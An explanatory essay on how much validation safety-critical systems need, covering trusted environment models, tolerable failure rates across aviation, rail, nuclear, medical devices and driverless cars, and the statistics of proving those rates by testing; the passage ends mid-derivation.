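# How much validation a safety-critical system needs, and how this depends on a trusted model of its environment

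## What it means to trust a safety-critical system

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill. Examples include railway signals, radiotherapy machines and the software that lands aircraft. Before such a system enters service, someone must decide that the evidence for it is good enough. An aviation authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration does this for airliner equipment, and the Department of Motor Vehicles does it for driverless cars in California. How much evidence they need depends on how often they can tolerate a failure, and heavily on whether they have a trusted model of the system's surroundings. A trusted model is one whose results regulators and experts accept as evidence about the real world for a stated purpose.

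Regulators can seldom establish that a safety-critical system is safe by counting its failures before they approve it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives the current rate of mid-air collisions for jet transports as about one per 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly a little over 75 million hours a year, so they average one such collision every eight or nine years. A regulator would need decades of accident records to tell whether a new collision-avoidance system had halved or doubled that rate, and passengers would be flying with the system throughout.

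So the people who decide have to infer danger from something other than deaths. In November 2026 the California department barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing the traffic. According to Waymo, there were no injuries or collisions at the closure. The department used the cars' behaviour to judge what they might do next. Its earlier decision to allow them on the freeways had also been a judgement about future driving.

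### The terms

Validation is the gathering of evidence that a system will behave acceptably in its real use. Verification is narrower. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *Software Testing and Analysis*, describe it as a check that two descriptions agree, such as a program and its design, whereas validation compares a description or a running system with what people need. *The Limits of Correctness* (Brian Cantwell Smith, 1985) gives the example of a contract for a refrigerator that specifies an inside temperature of 3 to 6 degrees Celsius, a maximum power of 200 watts and half a cubic metre of space. An inspector with a thermometer and a power meter can verify the delivered machine against that contract. A machine that passes may still weigh over a ton or fling projectiles when the door opens, because the buyer didn't think to forbid these things, and validation has to catch such problems. Formal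 verification is verification by mathematical proof, which shows that a system meets a stated property in every case a model allows.

Official usage distinguishes verification from validation less clearly. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines both as confirmation that a system fulfils its requirements, and adds "for a specific intended use" to the definition of validation. The textbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* points out that if "requirements" means the written document, engineers have no term for a system that fulfils the document but acts wrongly in circumstances the document does not cover. Much of the difficulty in judging a safety-critical system comes from such cases.

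The failure rate is the expected number of dangerous failures per hour, mile or use. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) explains why one system may need several rates. A railway might tolerate a signal that wrongly shows "stop" once in 10,000 hours, a little over a year, since the only result is delay. A wrong "go" can kill, so the study's illustrative figure for that failure is once in 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years of operation for a single signal.

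An environment model is a mathematical description of a system's surroundings, including how other people and machines behave. Traffic lights that respond to waiting vehicles depend on a simple one. Metal detectors under the road trigger the signal change, so the designers have in effect described a road user as something that contains a lot of iron and crosses the junction within a certain time. Many bicycles contain too little metal to trigger the lights, and Smith once saw a tractor only halfway across when the cross-traffic got a green light.

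A simulator is a program that runs the system against a model of its environment. An engineer could run the traffic-light software for a million simulated hours, with vehicles arriving from every direction. But if every simulated vehicle contained enough iron to be detected, the engineer would not learn that a cyclist might wait at a red light that never changes.

Operating conditions are the places, weather, speeds and situations for which a system is approved. In driving, they are usually called the operational design domain. For the refrigerator, they include being upright, on Earth and plugged in. Makers can change these conditions without changing the machine, as Waymo did after an incident on 20 April 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, an empty car detected possibly impassable flood water on a road with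 a 40 mph limit, slowed down, and drove on. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude further conditions in which its cars were likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

### Three places for a mistake

When a system passes its tests and then hurts someone, the mistake can be in the requirement, in the system itself, or in the model of the environment that its builders tested it against.

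The National Research Council's committee separates requirements from specifications by where each applies. A requirement concerns the physical world, such as that two cars must not collide at a junction. A specification concerns only what the software does at its own edge, such as which signals it sends to which lamps. Assumptions about the environment must connect the two, in this case that the lamps obey the signals and drivers stop at red. The case for safety therefore has to show first that the program meets its specification, which a computer can in principle check, and second that the specification and the assumptions together ensure that the requirement is met. Experts on roads and drivers have to confirm the second part, because no one can derive drivers' habits from the code.

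A requirement is wrong when it omits something people wanted. Smith imagines a program that must split a number C into A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that it does so, types in 14, and gets back 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the programmer forgot to exclude 1 from the requirement.

In other cases everyone agrees on the requirement, but the system fails to meet it. Drivers in the United States must stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars in certain circumstances stopped for such a bus and then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

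In the accident at Warsaw airport in September 1993, the description of the world was at fault. An Airbus A320 landed in heavy winds and slid on a film of water for nine seconds before reverse thrust, which helps slow the aircraft, came on. It overran the runway and hit an embankment. One pilot died, and 53 other people suffered serious injuries. The software blocked reverse thrust unless the landing gear on both sides was compressed, because the designers had assumed that an aircraft without compressed gear was in the air. According to the committee, the software met its specification flawlessly, but the assumption was false on that runway. The official investigation blamed the crew for not abandoning the landing, though it also noted the software's deficiencies.

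A wrong assumption can also make a reliability estimate wrong. The committee describes a protection system for an industrial plant that may fail once in a thousand demands, on the assumption that the plant will need it no more than ten times a year. That means at most about one failure a century. If the plant needs it a thousand times a year, the system will fail about once a year, even though its reliability per demand is the same.

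The committee holds that circumstances outside the written assumptions cause far more failures than coding errors do, and often worse ones. This judgement rests on engineers' experience, not a count of failures, and real cases do not always fit neatly into one category. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says Waymo's cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the zone. Either could come from a flaw in the software, or from test scenarios in which construction zones looked unlike the real ones. The distinction still matters for deciding what to do next, because more testing against the same model of the environment can expose further faults in the system but will not correct a fault in the model.

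### What a test against a model can show

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, indicated that a large group of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The officers who assessed the warning thought an attack unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York at the time. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals back to Earth, which the designers had not allowed for.

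Smith uses the episode to ask what a proof of the warning program would have been worth. A test covers only the cases that someone tries, which is why the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in 1969 that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". A proof covers every case in the model. But the designers would have written both the specification and the program for a sky without a moon, so the proof would have shown that the two agreed, and the station would still have raised the alarm. Smith wanted computer scientists to call such results "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". By this argument, simulation has the same limit as proof, because its scenarios also come from the model and so can't show whether the model matches the world.

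Taken strictly, this would count against all of engineering, because engineering always relies on models. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, accepts the premise but draws a milder conclusion. Proving a theorem about the real world means proving it about a mathematical model, which people then use to make predictions they can check. No amount of checking shows that the model is right. Newton's laws fail for electrons, but they were accurate enough to land a man on the moon. A regulator needs to know whether a model is accurate enough for one purpose, and finding out takes observation as well as mathematics.

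A model can also make a system look safer or less safe than it is. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026), a review of 235 studies, distinguishes "false confidence", when a simulator is less demanding than reality and hides failures, from "false alarms", when it produces failures that never occur on a road. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence is the greater danger for whoever has to approve the system, because an unsafe system's test results then look the same as a safe one's.

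### Aircraft and cars

Smith thought that models work best where the relevant objects and relations are regular and known beforehand, and gave the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport as a relatively good example. Aircraft collision avoidance comes close to meeting these conditions. The systems in use, TCAS and its successor ACAS X, track nearby aircraft and tell the pilot to climb, descend or level off in the last minute before a possible collision. Most encounters involve only one other aircraft. Katz and colleagues explain that the versions of ACAS X that give vertical instructions describe the situation with five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous instruction. Designers can test against an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move near one another,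 built largely from radar records. This environment still includes people. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, two aircraft collided after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with the advice from TCAS. But pilots have procedures and training, so the authorities were able to set a rule that the collision-avoidance instruction takes priority in such a conflict, and they did.

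Nobody can list all the people, weather and objects that a driverless car will meet. Within twelve months, Waymo issued recalls over school buses, flood water and construction zones. Then, in November 2026, it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice on one day, once because they had entered closed freeway lanes and once because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Any human driver would recognise these situations, but it is hard to see how five numbers could describe any of them. Engineers can add a police officer's raised hand to a simulator once they know that it causes trouble, but they cannot add situations they have not thought of. Crash records from real driving therefore matter more for cars than for aircraft. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a paper on the safety of automated driving,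 concludes that developers can reduce the uncertainty of an open world but never eliminate it.

The aircraft case is easier, but it comes with no guarantee either. In Stanford HAI's interview *The Evolution of Safety* (2025), Mykel Kochenderfer, a Stanford professor whose early work led to ACAS X, said that simulation can only help to build a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One can always run more simulations, and "there's no hard guarantee that your model didn't miss something". If the model is too coarse, its users may grossly overestimate the system's safety, or underestimate it. Kochenderfer recommends simulating rigorously, starting with a limited deployment, using the results to correct the models, and expanding gradually. That seems sensible, but Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that testing on public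 roads exposes other road users to the failures it is meant to find.

Someone deciding whether to trust a safety-critical system can first set a tolerable failure rate, then work out how much testing would demonstrate it, which is usually more than anyone can do. The next step is to judge whether the environment model can be trusted. If it can, engineers can estimate how often rare failures occur by simulation, prove some properties, and keep the system within the conditions the model covers. Without a trusted model, regulators have to rely much more on operating experience and on standards for what other evidence developers must provide.

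## Setting the failure rate a system must meet

The best-known tolerable failure rate comes from aviation. An equipment failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, which engineers write as 10⁻⁹ per hour. One aircraft would have to stay in the air for 114,000 years to fly that long. Other industries use quite different figures, and some use none. The right figure depends on how much danger people should accept, which no experiment can determine.

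### Aviation's one in a billion

British regulators arrived at 10⁻⁹ while certifying Concorde, according to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance for makers of airliners. The JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, written by the Joint Aviation Authorities that used to coordinate European rules, sets out the reasoning. Serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes had happened about once per million flight hours. About a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. It seemed reasonable that new designs should do no worse, so all the system failures that could cause a serious accident should together occur no more than once in ten million hours:

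10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

A total like this is awkward to apply, because nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets it until engineers have analysed every system on board. The regulators wanted a limit for one failure condition at a time. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and its occupants, such as the loss of all flight controls, whatever combination of faults produces it. They assumed, "arbitrarily" in the JAA's own word, that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that would prevent it from flying on and landing safely, and they gave each an equal share:

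10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The accident rate and the one-tenth share came roughly from experience, but the figure of 100 conditions did not. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, their rates would add up to three times the intended total.

Current American guidance uses 10⁻⁹ only for the worst of five classes of failure condition. The limits are order-of-magnitude figures, and the FAA may accept a result up to three times higher for the two strictest.

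| Class | Typical effect | Allowed likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | Any | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
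| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

"Extremely improbable" means nobody expects the condition to occur during the working life of all aircraft of one type. Suppose a type has 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. A single condition at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would then occur 0.06 times on average. A hundred such conditions would together occur six times on average, so the rule is less strict for the aircraft as a whole than for any single condition.

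As well as meeting the number, designers must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and must show that the result would not be catastrophic. The FAA counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the maker can show that they are independent. For example, two hydraulic systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours would both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, if the failures were independent. But if a bursting tyre can cut both lines, and does so once in ten million hours, the double failure happens about a thousand times more often than that. The agency therefore wants the numbers to supplement engineering judgement rather than replace it. A calculated rate of 10⁻⁹ does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

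The figure also leaves out software errors. The JAA thought it infeasible to assess how many errors remain in finished software, or of what kinds, and referred makers to separate standards for developing it. Those standards call for development assurance, which is evidence about how carefully engineers specified, built and checked a system rather than how often it fails. People still quote the figure for software. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour as an example of what an aircraft's flight control might require.

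The FAA also exempts emergency lighting and certain evacuation aids from the probability limits, and instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. So many factors can lead to an evacuation that the agency has not been able to define scenarios for makers to test against. It does publish accepted probabilities for environmental factors and flight conditions, which makers can use in their calculations. So even within aviation, regulators set a numerical limit only where they have an agreed description of the surroundings.

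### Factories, railways, reactors and medical devices

IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic systems, has four safety integrity levels. Each level has one range of failure rates for equipment that acts only when something goes wrong and another for equipment that runs continuously.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use |
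|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers choose a level by working back from the accident rate they can tolerate. For example, a chemical tank's pressure might rise dangerously once in ten years, and its owners might tolerate an explosion once in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail on no more than one in 2,000 of those occasions, which puts it in level 3. This result is only as accurate as the estimate of how often the pressure rises.

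The level also determines how rigorous the development must be, since nobody can calculate a failure rate for software from its parts. An engineer who follows every technique recommended for level 4 has strong evidence that the software was developed rigorously, but hasn't measured a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

Railway engineers use a tolerable hazard rate, the highest acceptable frequency of a dangerous state such as a signal wrongly showing "go". If a wrong signal causes a collision one time in ten, and people will tolerate one such collision in a billion hours, the signal may fail once in 100 million hours. The "one in ten" depends on how often trains approach and what their drivers can see, so it comes from a model of the environment, however simple. For technical systems, Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136 sets the limit at 10⁻⁹ per operating hour where a failure could lead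 directly to an accident with many deaths, and at 10⁻⁷ where the accident would typically affect very few people. Littlewood notes that people have mentioned 10⁻¹² for some railway uses, which would be one failure in 114 million years.

In nuclear power the usual measure is core-damage frequency, the expected number of times per year that overheating seriously damages a reactor's fuel. In *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999), the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group set a target of 10⁻⁴ per year for existing plants and 10⁻⁵ for future ones. With about 440 reactors in operation, a rate of 10⁻⁴ at each would mean one damaged core worldwide about every 23 years.

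Targets for the parts of a plant can be much looser than the target for the whole plant. According to Littlewood, the software-based primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, could fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when the reactor needed it. With one demand a year, a system that just met this target would fail about once every 1,000 years, ten times too often for a core-damage target of 10⁻⁴ per year. But Sizewell B also has a second protection system that does not use computers. If that system also failed once in 1,000 demands, and the two failed independently, both would fail only once in a million demands.

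Makers of medical devices have no comparable number to meet. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of these devices, lets manufacturers define acceptable risk and has them weigh any remaining risk above that level against the medical benefit. An implant that kills one patient in 1,000 could be a good choice for people with a heart condition that would otherwise kill 100 in 1,000, but it would be indefensible as a fitness aid. The acceptable failure rate therefore depends on the use, and a maker who wants to sell to healthier patients has to justify the device's risk again.

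### Comparing a driverless car with a human driver

Human drivers have a known safety record, so most proposals compare driverless cars with them. The result depends on which drivers are chosen, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a stricter comparison and aims for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that this is already the legal benchmark for judging how people drive.

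*Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, describes how the government chose this standard. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had offered three options: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. All respondents agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer. When ministers later proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one.

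The government's draft principles include no numerical target. The government expects too little driving in the short to medium term for a statistically significant result, and crash figures arrive only after a car is authorised. Assessors would instead look at behaviour, such as how a car controls its speed, anticipates hazards and deals with other road users. The government considers that cars which behave like careful and competent drivers will, collectively, be as safe as such drivers. That is plausible for ordinary driving but less convincing for rare situations that no assessor thinks to include, where a car may do something no careful driver would.

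The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires that fully automated vehicles be free of unreasonable risk, which it defines as a higher risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing such vehicles to market, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it also keeps the vehicles free of unreasonable risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026, mainly by adding requirements for automated valet parking, but did not change the figure.

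The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) points out that the 10⁻⁷ figure comes from aggregate accident data and does not account for competently and carefully driven vehicles, although the rules require manufacturers to do so where data exist. The JRC also suggests that raising the acceptance criteria over time may be good practice.

### From deaths per mile to failures per hour

American road statistics count deaths per mile, so comparing them with the European figure requires a speed. The NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) puts deaths in 2025 at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. At an average of 30 mph, a vehicle takes 3.33 million hours to cover 100 million miles, so the hourly rate is:

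(1.10 ÷ 100,000,000 miles) × 30 miles per hour = 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per vehicle hour

That is one death in about three million hours. At 60 mph the same rate per mile gives 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, so an hourly figure for cars should include the speed it assumes. Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that the rate for the first half of 2026 was lower, at 1.02 per 100 million miles. The full-year rate for 2025 is a safer basis, because the rate for the first half of that year, 1.05, was also lower than the rate for the whole year.

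A driverless car that exactly met the European figure of 10⁻⁷ in the United States would be involved in about 70% fewer deaths per hour than the average American vehicle, assuming an average speed of 30 mph. The improvement over a careful driver would be smaller, but nobody has good data on how much smaller.

The road figure of 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ is 330 times aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹, but the two measure different things, so the ratio does not show that driving is 330 times too dangerous. The aviation limit applies to one failure condition out of an assumed hundred, which makes the comparable total 10⁻⁷. That total covers only accidents caused by the aircraft's systems, whereas the road figure covers every cause, including drunk drivers and pedestrians who step out without looking. The road figure also counts deaths, while the aviation total counts serious accidents, each of which can kill hundreds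 of people. Finally, the road figure is an observed result, whereas the FAA states that its values are for use in analysing a design and do not represent goals or expectations for the accident rate.

A fairer comparison would use the historical rate from which aviation regulators started, one serious accident per million flight hours. That is about three times the present American rate of deaths per vehicle hour. This does not mean that airliners used to be three times as dangerous as cars are now, either, since an airliner carries far more people and covers many more miles in an hour.

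### Are the reasons for these numbers any good?

Aviation's figure is based on past performance, on the principle that new aircraft should be no worse than old ones. An advantage is that it starts from a level of danger people already tolerated. But a constant rate allows more accidents as traffic grows. Jets now fly roughly 75 million hours a year, so a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour would permit seven or eight serious accidents a year from system faults alone. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because the safety achieved in service remains acceptable. That record is good evidence for the whole approach, including the ban on catastrophic single failures, but it is weak evidence for the number itself, because nobody has tried the approach with a different one.

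Another way is to ask how much risk any one person should have to bear. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009), a review of how European countries regulate hazardous industry, found them converging on a limit of about one in a million per year for the chance that a plant kills a given member of the public. For major accidents, the limit is one in 1,000 per year for up to one death, and it falls by a factor of 100 for each tenfold increase in deaths. A plant could have an accident that kills ten people no more than once in 100,000 years. If regulators cared only about the expected number of deaths, they would allow it once in 10,000 years, so they are treating one large accident as worse than several small ones with the same total deaths.

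A limit on individual risk works even for a technology with no predecessor, but it does not transfer easily between activities. The 36,640 road deaths among about 340 million Americans amount to an average risk of roughly one in 9,300 per year, more than a hundred times the limit for a Danish neighbour of a chemical plant. Part of the difference is that drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, while the neighbour gets little from the plant. Pedestrians fit neither description very well. Converting a yearly limit into a failure rate also requires estimating how many hours people spend near the system and how often a failure would kill them.

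British safety law adds a duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for members of the public as generally unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, whoever creates the risk must reduce it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a £50 sensor, fitted to 10,000 cars, would prevent one death over the cars' lifetime. The sensors would cost £500,000 in total, well below the roughly £2 million at which British officials value preventing a road death. The maker should therefore fit them even if the cars already meet their target.

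Fixed thresholds give a maker no reason to improve a product once it has passed, and this approach corrects that. But its answer depends on estimates of cost and benefit, which usually come from the company that would have to pay. It also gives test engineers no failure rate to aim for. In practice, it works better alongside a numerical limit than in place of one.

The European rule for driverless cars is based on parity with what they replace. Parity is easy to explain and hard to argue against as a minimum, since a car that drives worse than people do makes the roads more dangerous. But a parity standard also accepts the faults of whatever is being replaced. Human driving kills more than 36,000 people a year in the United States, and few people would accept that record from a machine they hadn't grown up with. The comparison also has to cover the same places and conditions, so a driverless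 car that works only on quiet, dry streets should outperform people on those streets. The British draft includes this requirement explicitly, although the *Automated vehicles* consultation admits that local crash data are often too sparse or unreliable to make the comparison.

### When the average improves and some people are worse off

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has long worked on the safety of driverless cars, objects to judging them by the average alone. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), he argues that a lower total of deaths can conceal a transfer of risk to people such as pedestrians. For example, human drivers in a city might kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and the driverless cars that replace them might kill 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 30%, but deaths among pedestrians, who did not choose to ride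 in the cars, would rise by half.

An average can hide such a change even without automation. In 2025, American road deaths fell close to a record low while cyclist deaths reached a 40-year high, according to Carscoops' *US Road Deaths Are Nearing A Record Low* (2026). Anyone who looked only at the total would have thought the roads were getting safer for everyone.

The main reply is that refusing the trade also leads to deaths. In the imagined city, banning the cars would save ten pedestrians, but 40 occupants would die. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation made the general case for not waiting. They modelled many possible futures, and in most of them, allowing driverless cars when they were only 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

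This seems right about the total, but regulators can often avoid choosing between improving the total and protecting pedestrians by requiring the developer to fix the cause. If the cars hit more pedestrians because they recognise people poorly in the dark, the developer can improve the sensors or keep the cars off the road at night, and occupants keep most of the benefit. The reply is stronger where no such remedy exists. The disagreement is then a moral one, about whether saving more lives can justify extra danger to people who did not consent to it.

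Lawmakers have already adopted part of Koopman's point. The European Commission's 2022 rules forbid vehicle designs that rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of its occupants. EU railway law sets separate safety targets for passengers, staff, level-crossing users and trespassers. When the EU revised them in 2012, trespassers accounted for 60% of deaths and level-crossing users for 29%, so a target for passengers alone would have left out most of the people trains kill. In Britain, the *Automated vehicles* consultation says that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group. Its draft principle is weaker, since makers need only avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group, which seems to leave room for a small one.

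The consultation also cites research by Waymo over 56.7 million driverless miles, which found that, compared with human drivers, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. These figures suggest that Waymo's cars had not moved the danger from their passengers to people outside. But they cover only one company's cars, and they count injuries, which are much more common than deaths. A separate limit on deaths for each group would be harder to check than a single limit for everyone, because each group suffers only a fraction of the deaths, so measuring its rate takes correspondingly more driving.

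## Working out how much testing would show that rate

The most direct evidence that a system meets its target is a long period of use without a failure. Engineers can calculate how long that period must be, and for the failure rates used in aviation it is centuries.

### The 3/r rule

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without a failure is exp(−rT). A system that fails once in 1,000 hours on average has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 hours and a 5% chance of surviving 3,000. If it does survive 3,000 hours, then either its failure rate is lower than one in 1,000 or the testers have seen something that happens at most one time in 20. Engineers call this 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. For any rate r:

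exp(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

The same rule gives the confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the observations. After T hours without a failure, the bound is 3/T at 95% confidence and 4.6/T at 99%. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists both multipliers in its tables for engineers.

To show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a maker needs 3 billion failure-free hours. A thousand units running day and night accumulate 8.76 million hours a year, so the test would take about 342 years. Modest targets take much less testing. The rule also works for systems that act on demand. For example, a reactor protection system that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands needs about 3,000 simulated demands without a failure.

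A confidence of 95% means that a system exactly at the limit would pass the test only one time in 20, not that the tested system has a 95% chance of being safe. Systems that are safer than required can also fail the test. One that is twice as safe as required would have 1.5 failures on average during the test, and would pass, which requires no failures, only 22% of the time. Even a system ten times safer than required would fail the test about one time in four.

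### What one failure costs

If the system fails during the test, its makers can leave it unchanged and keep testing. They then need more hours to reach the same confidence, because the failure is evidence that the system doesn't meet its target. For a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour at 95% confidence, the required test hours increase with the number of failures as follows:

| Failures seen | Hours needed | Years with 1,000 units |
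|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 billion | 342 |
| 1 | 4.7 billion | 542 |
| 2 | 6.3 billion | 719 |
| 3 | 7.8 billion | 885 |
| 10 | 17.0 billion | 1,936 |

Testers sometimes forget this. STAT T&E COE (2013), a US military centre for test statistics, describes a popular rule of thumb in which the test runs for three times the target mean time between failures and one failure is allowed, which gives 80% confidence rather than 95%.

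The makers will usually want to repair the fault instead, but the repair produces a different program, so on a strict view the count starts again from zero. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, compare a program that ran for 10,000 hours without failing with one that failed ten times in 10,000 hours and had all ten faults repaired. Neither has any known faults, but anyone running the repaired program for another 10,000 hours should expect to find more faults.

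### Counting on repairs

Starting again from zero after each repair seems wasteful, since a program usually fails less often as engineers remove its bugs. Reliability-growth models use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict the failure rate after the latest repair. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, calculated how much such a model could shorten the testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

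Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One of these failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than one in 1,000 after its sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of its failure rates and extended it to the level that a flight-control computer might need. With ten inputs a second and a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, that level is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The line reached that level after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even for a slow system with one input a minute, which testers could run at 1,000 times normal speed, it would take between 19 and 66 years.

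These figures optimistically assume that the trend continues far beyond the data. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that reliability improves more slowly over time because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and removes less danger. In a command-and-control system they studied, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure when 40 failures had occurred, and 70 times when 130 had occurred. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and testing can rule that out only by running the program for a long time again.

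### Separately written versions

Several teams could also write the same program and let the versions vote, so that a mistake in one version does no harm. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that is about one system failure in 93 million hours. Engineers could support the claim by running each version on about three million test inputs without a failure, which is practical.

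Butler and Finelli object that the calculation depends on independence, which no feasible test can establish. Without independence, the same three versions could produce a system that fails as often as once in 100 hours. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. Testers who ran this system for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low. To rule out this error, they would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

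There is experimental evidence that versions fail together. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The average version failed on seven inputs in 10,000. Joint failures were so much more common than independence predicts that Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. According to Daniels and Tudor, a later analysis of the same data found that a vote among three versions cut failures by a factor of between five and nine. Multiplying the failure probabilities, as if failures were independent, would have given a factor of nearly 500 at the average failure rate, greatly overstating the benefit of voting.

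This is partly because different programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. The teams also share a specification, and if it is wrong, every version can be wrong in the same way.

Cost used to be another obstacle to N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions cheap, and that people have started experimenting with the method again. Cheap versions make joint failures easier to study in ordinary programs, but they do not shorten the testing needed to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Versions from one language model may well also share more mistakes than versions from separate teams.

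### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other direction, by asking what someone should expect of a system that has never failed. They used Bayesian statistics, which combines a person's earlier beliefs with new evidence. To represent someone who knows almost nothing about the system, they treated every possible failure rate as equally plausible beforehand. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is then:

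t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

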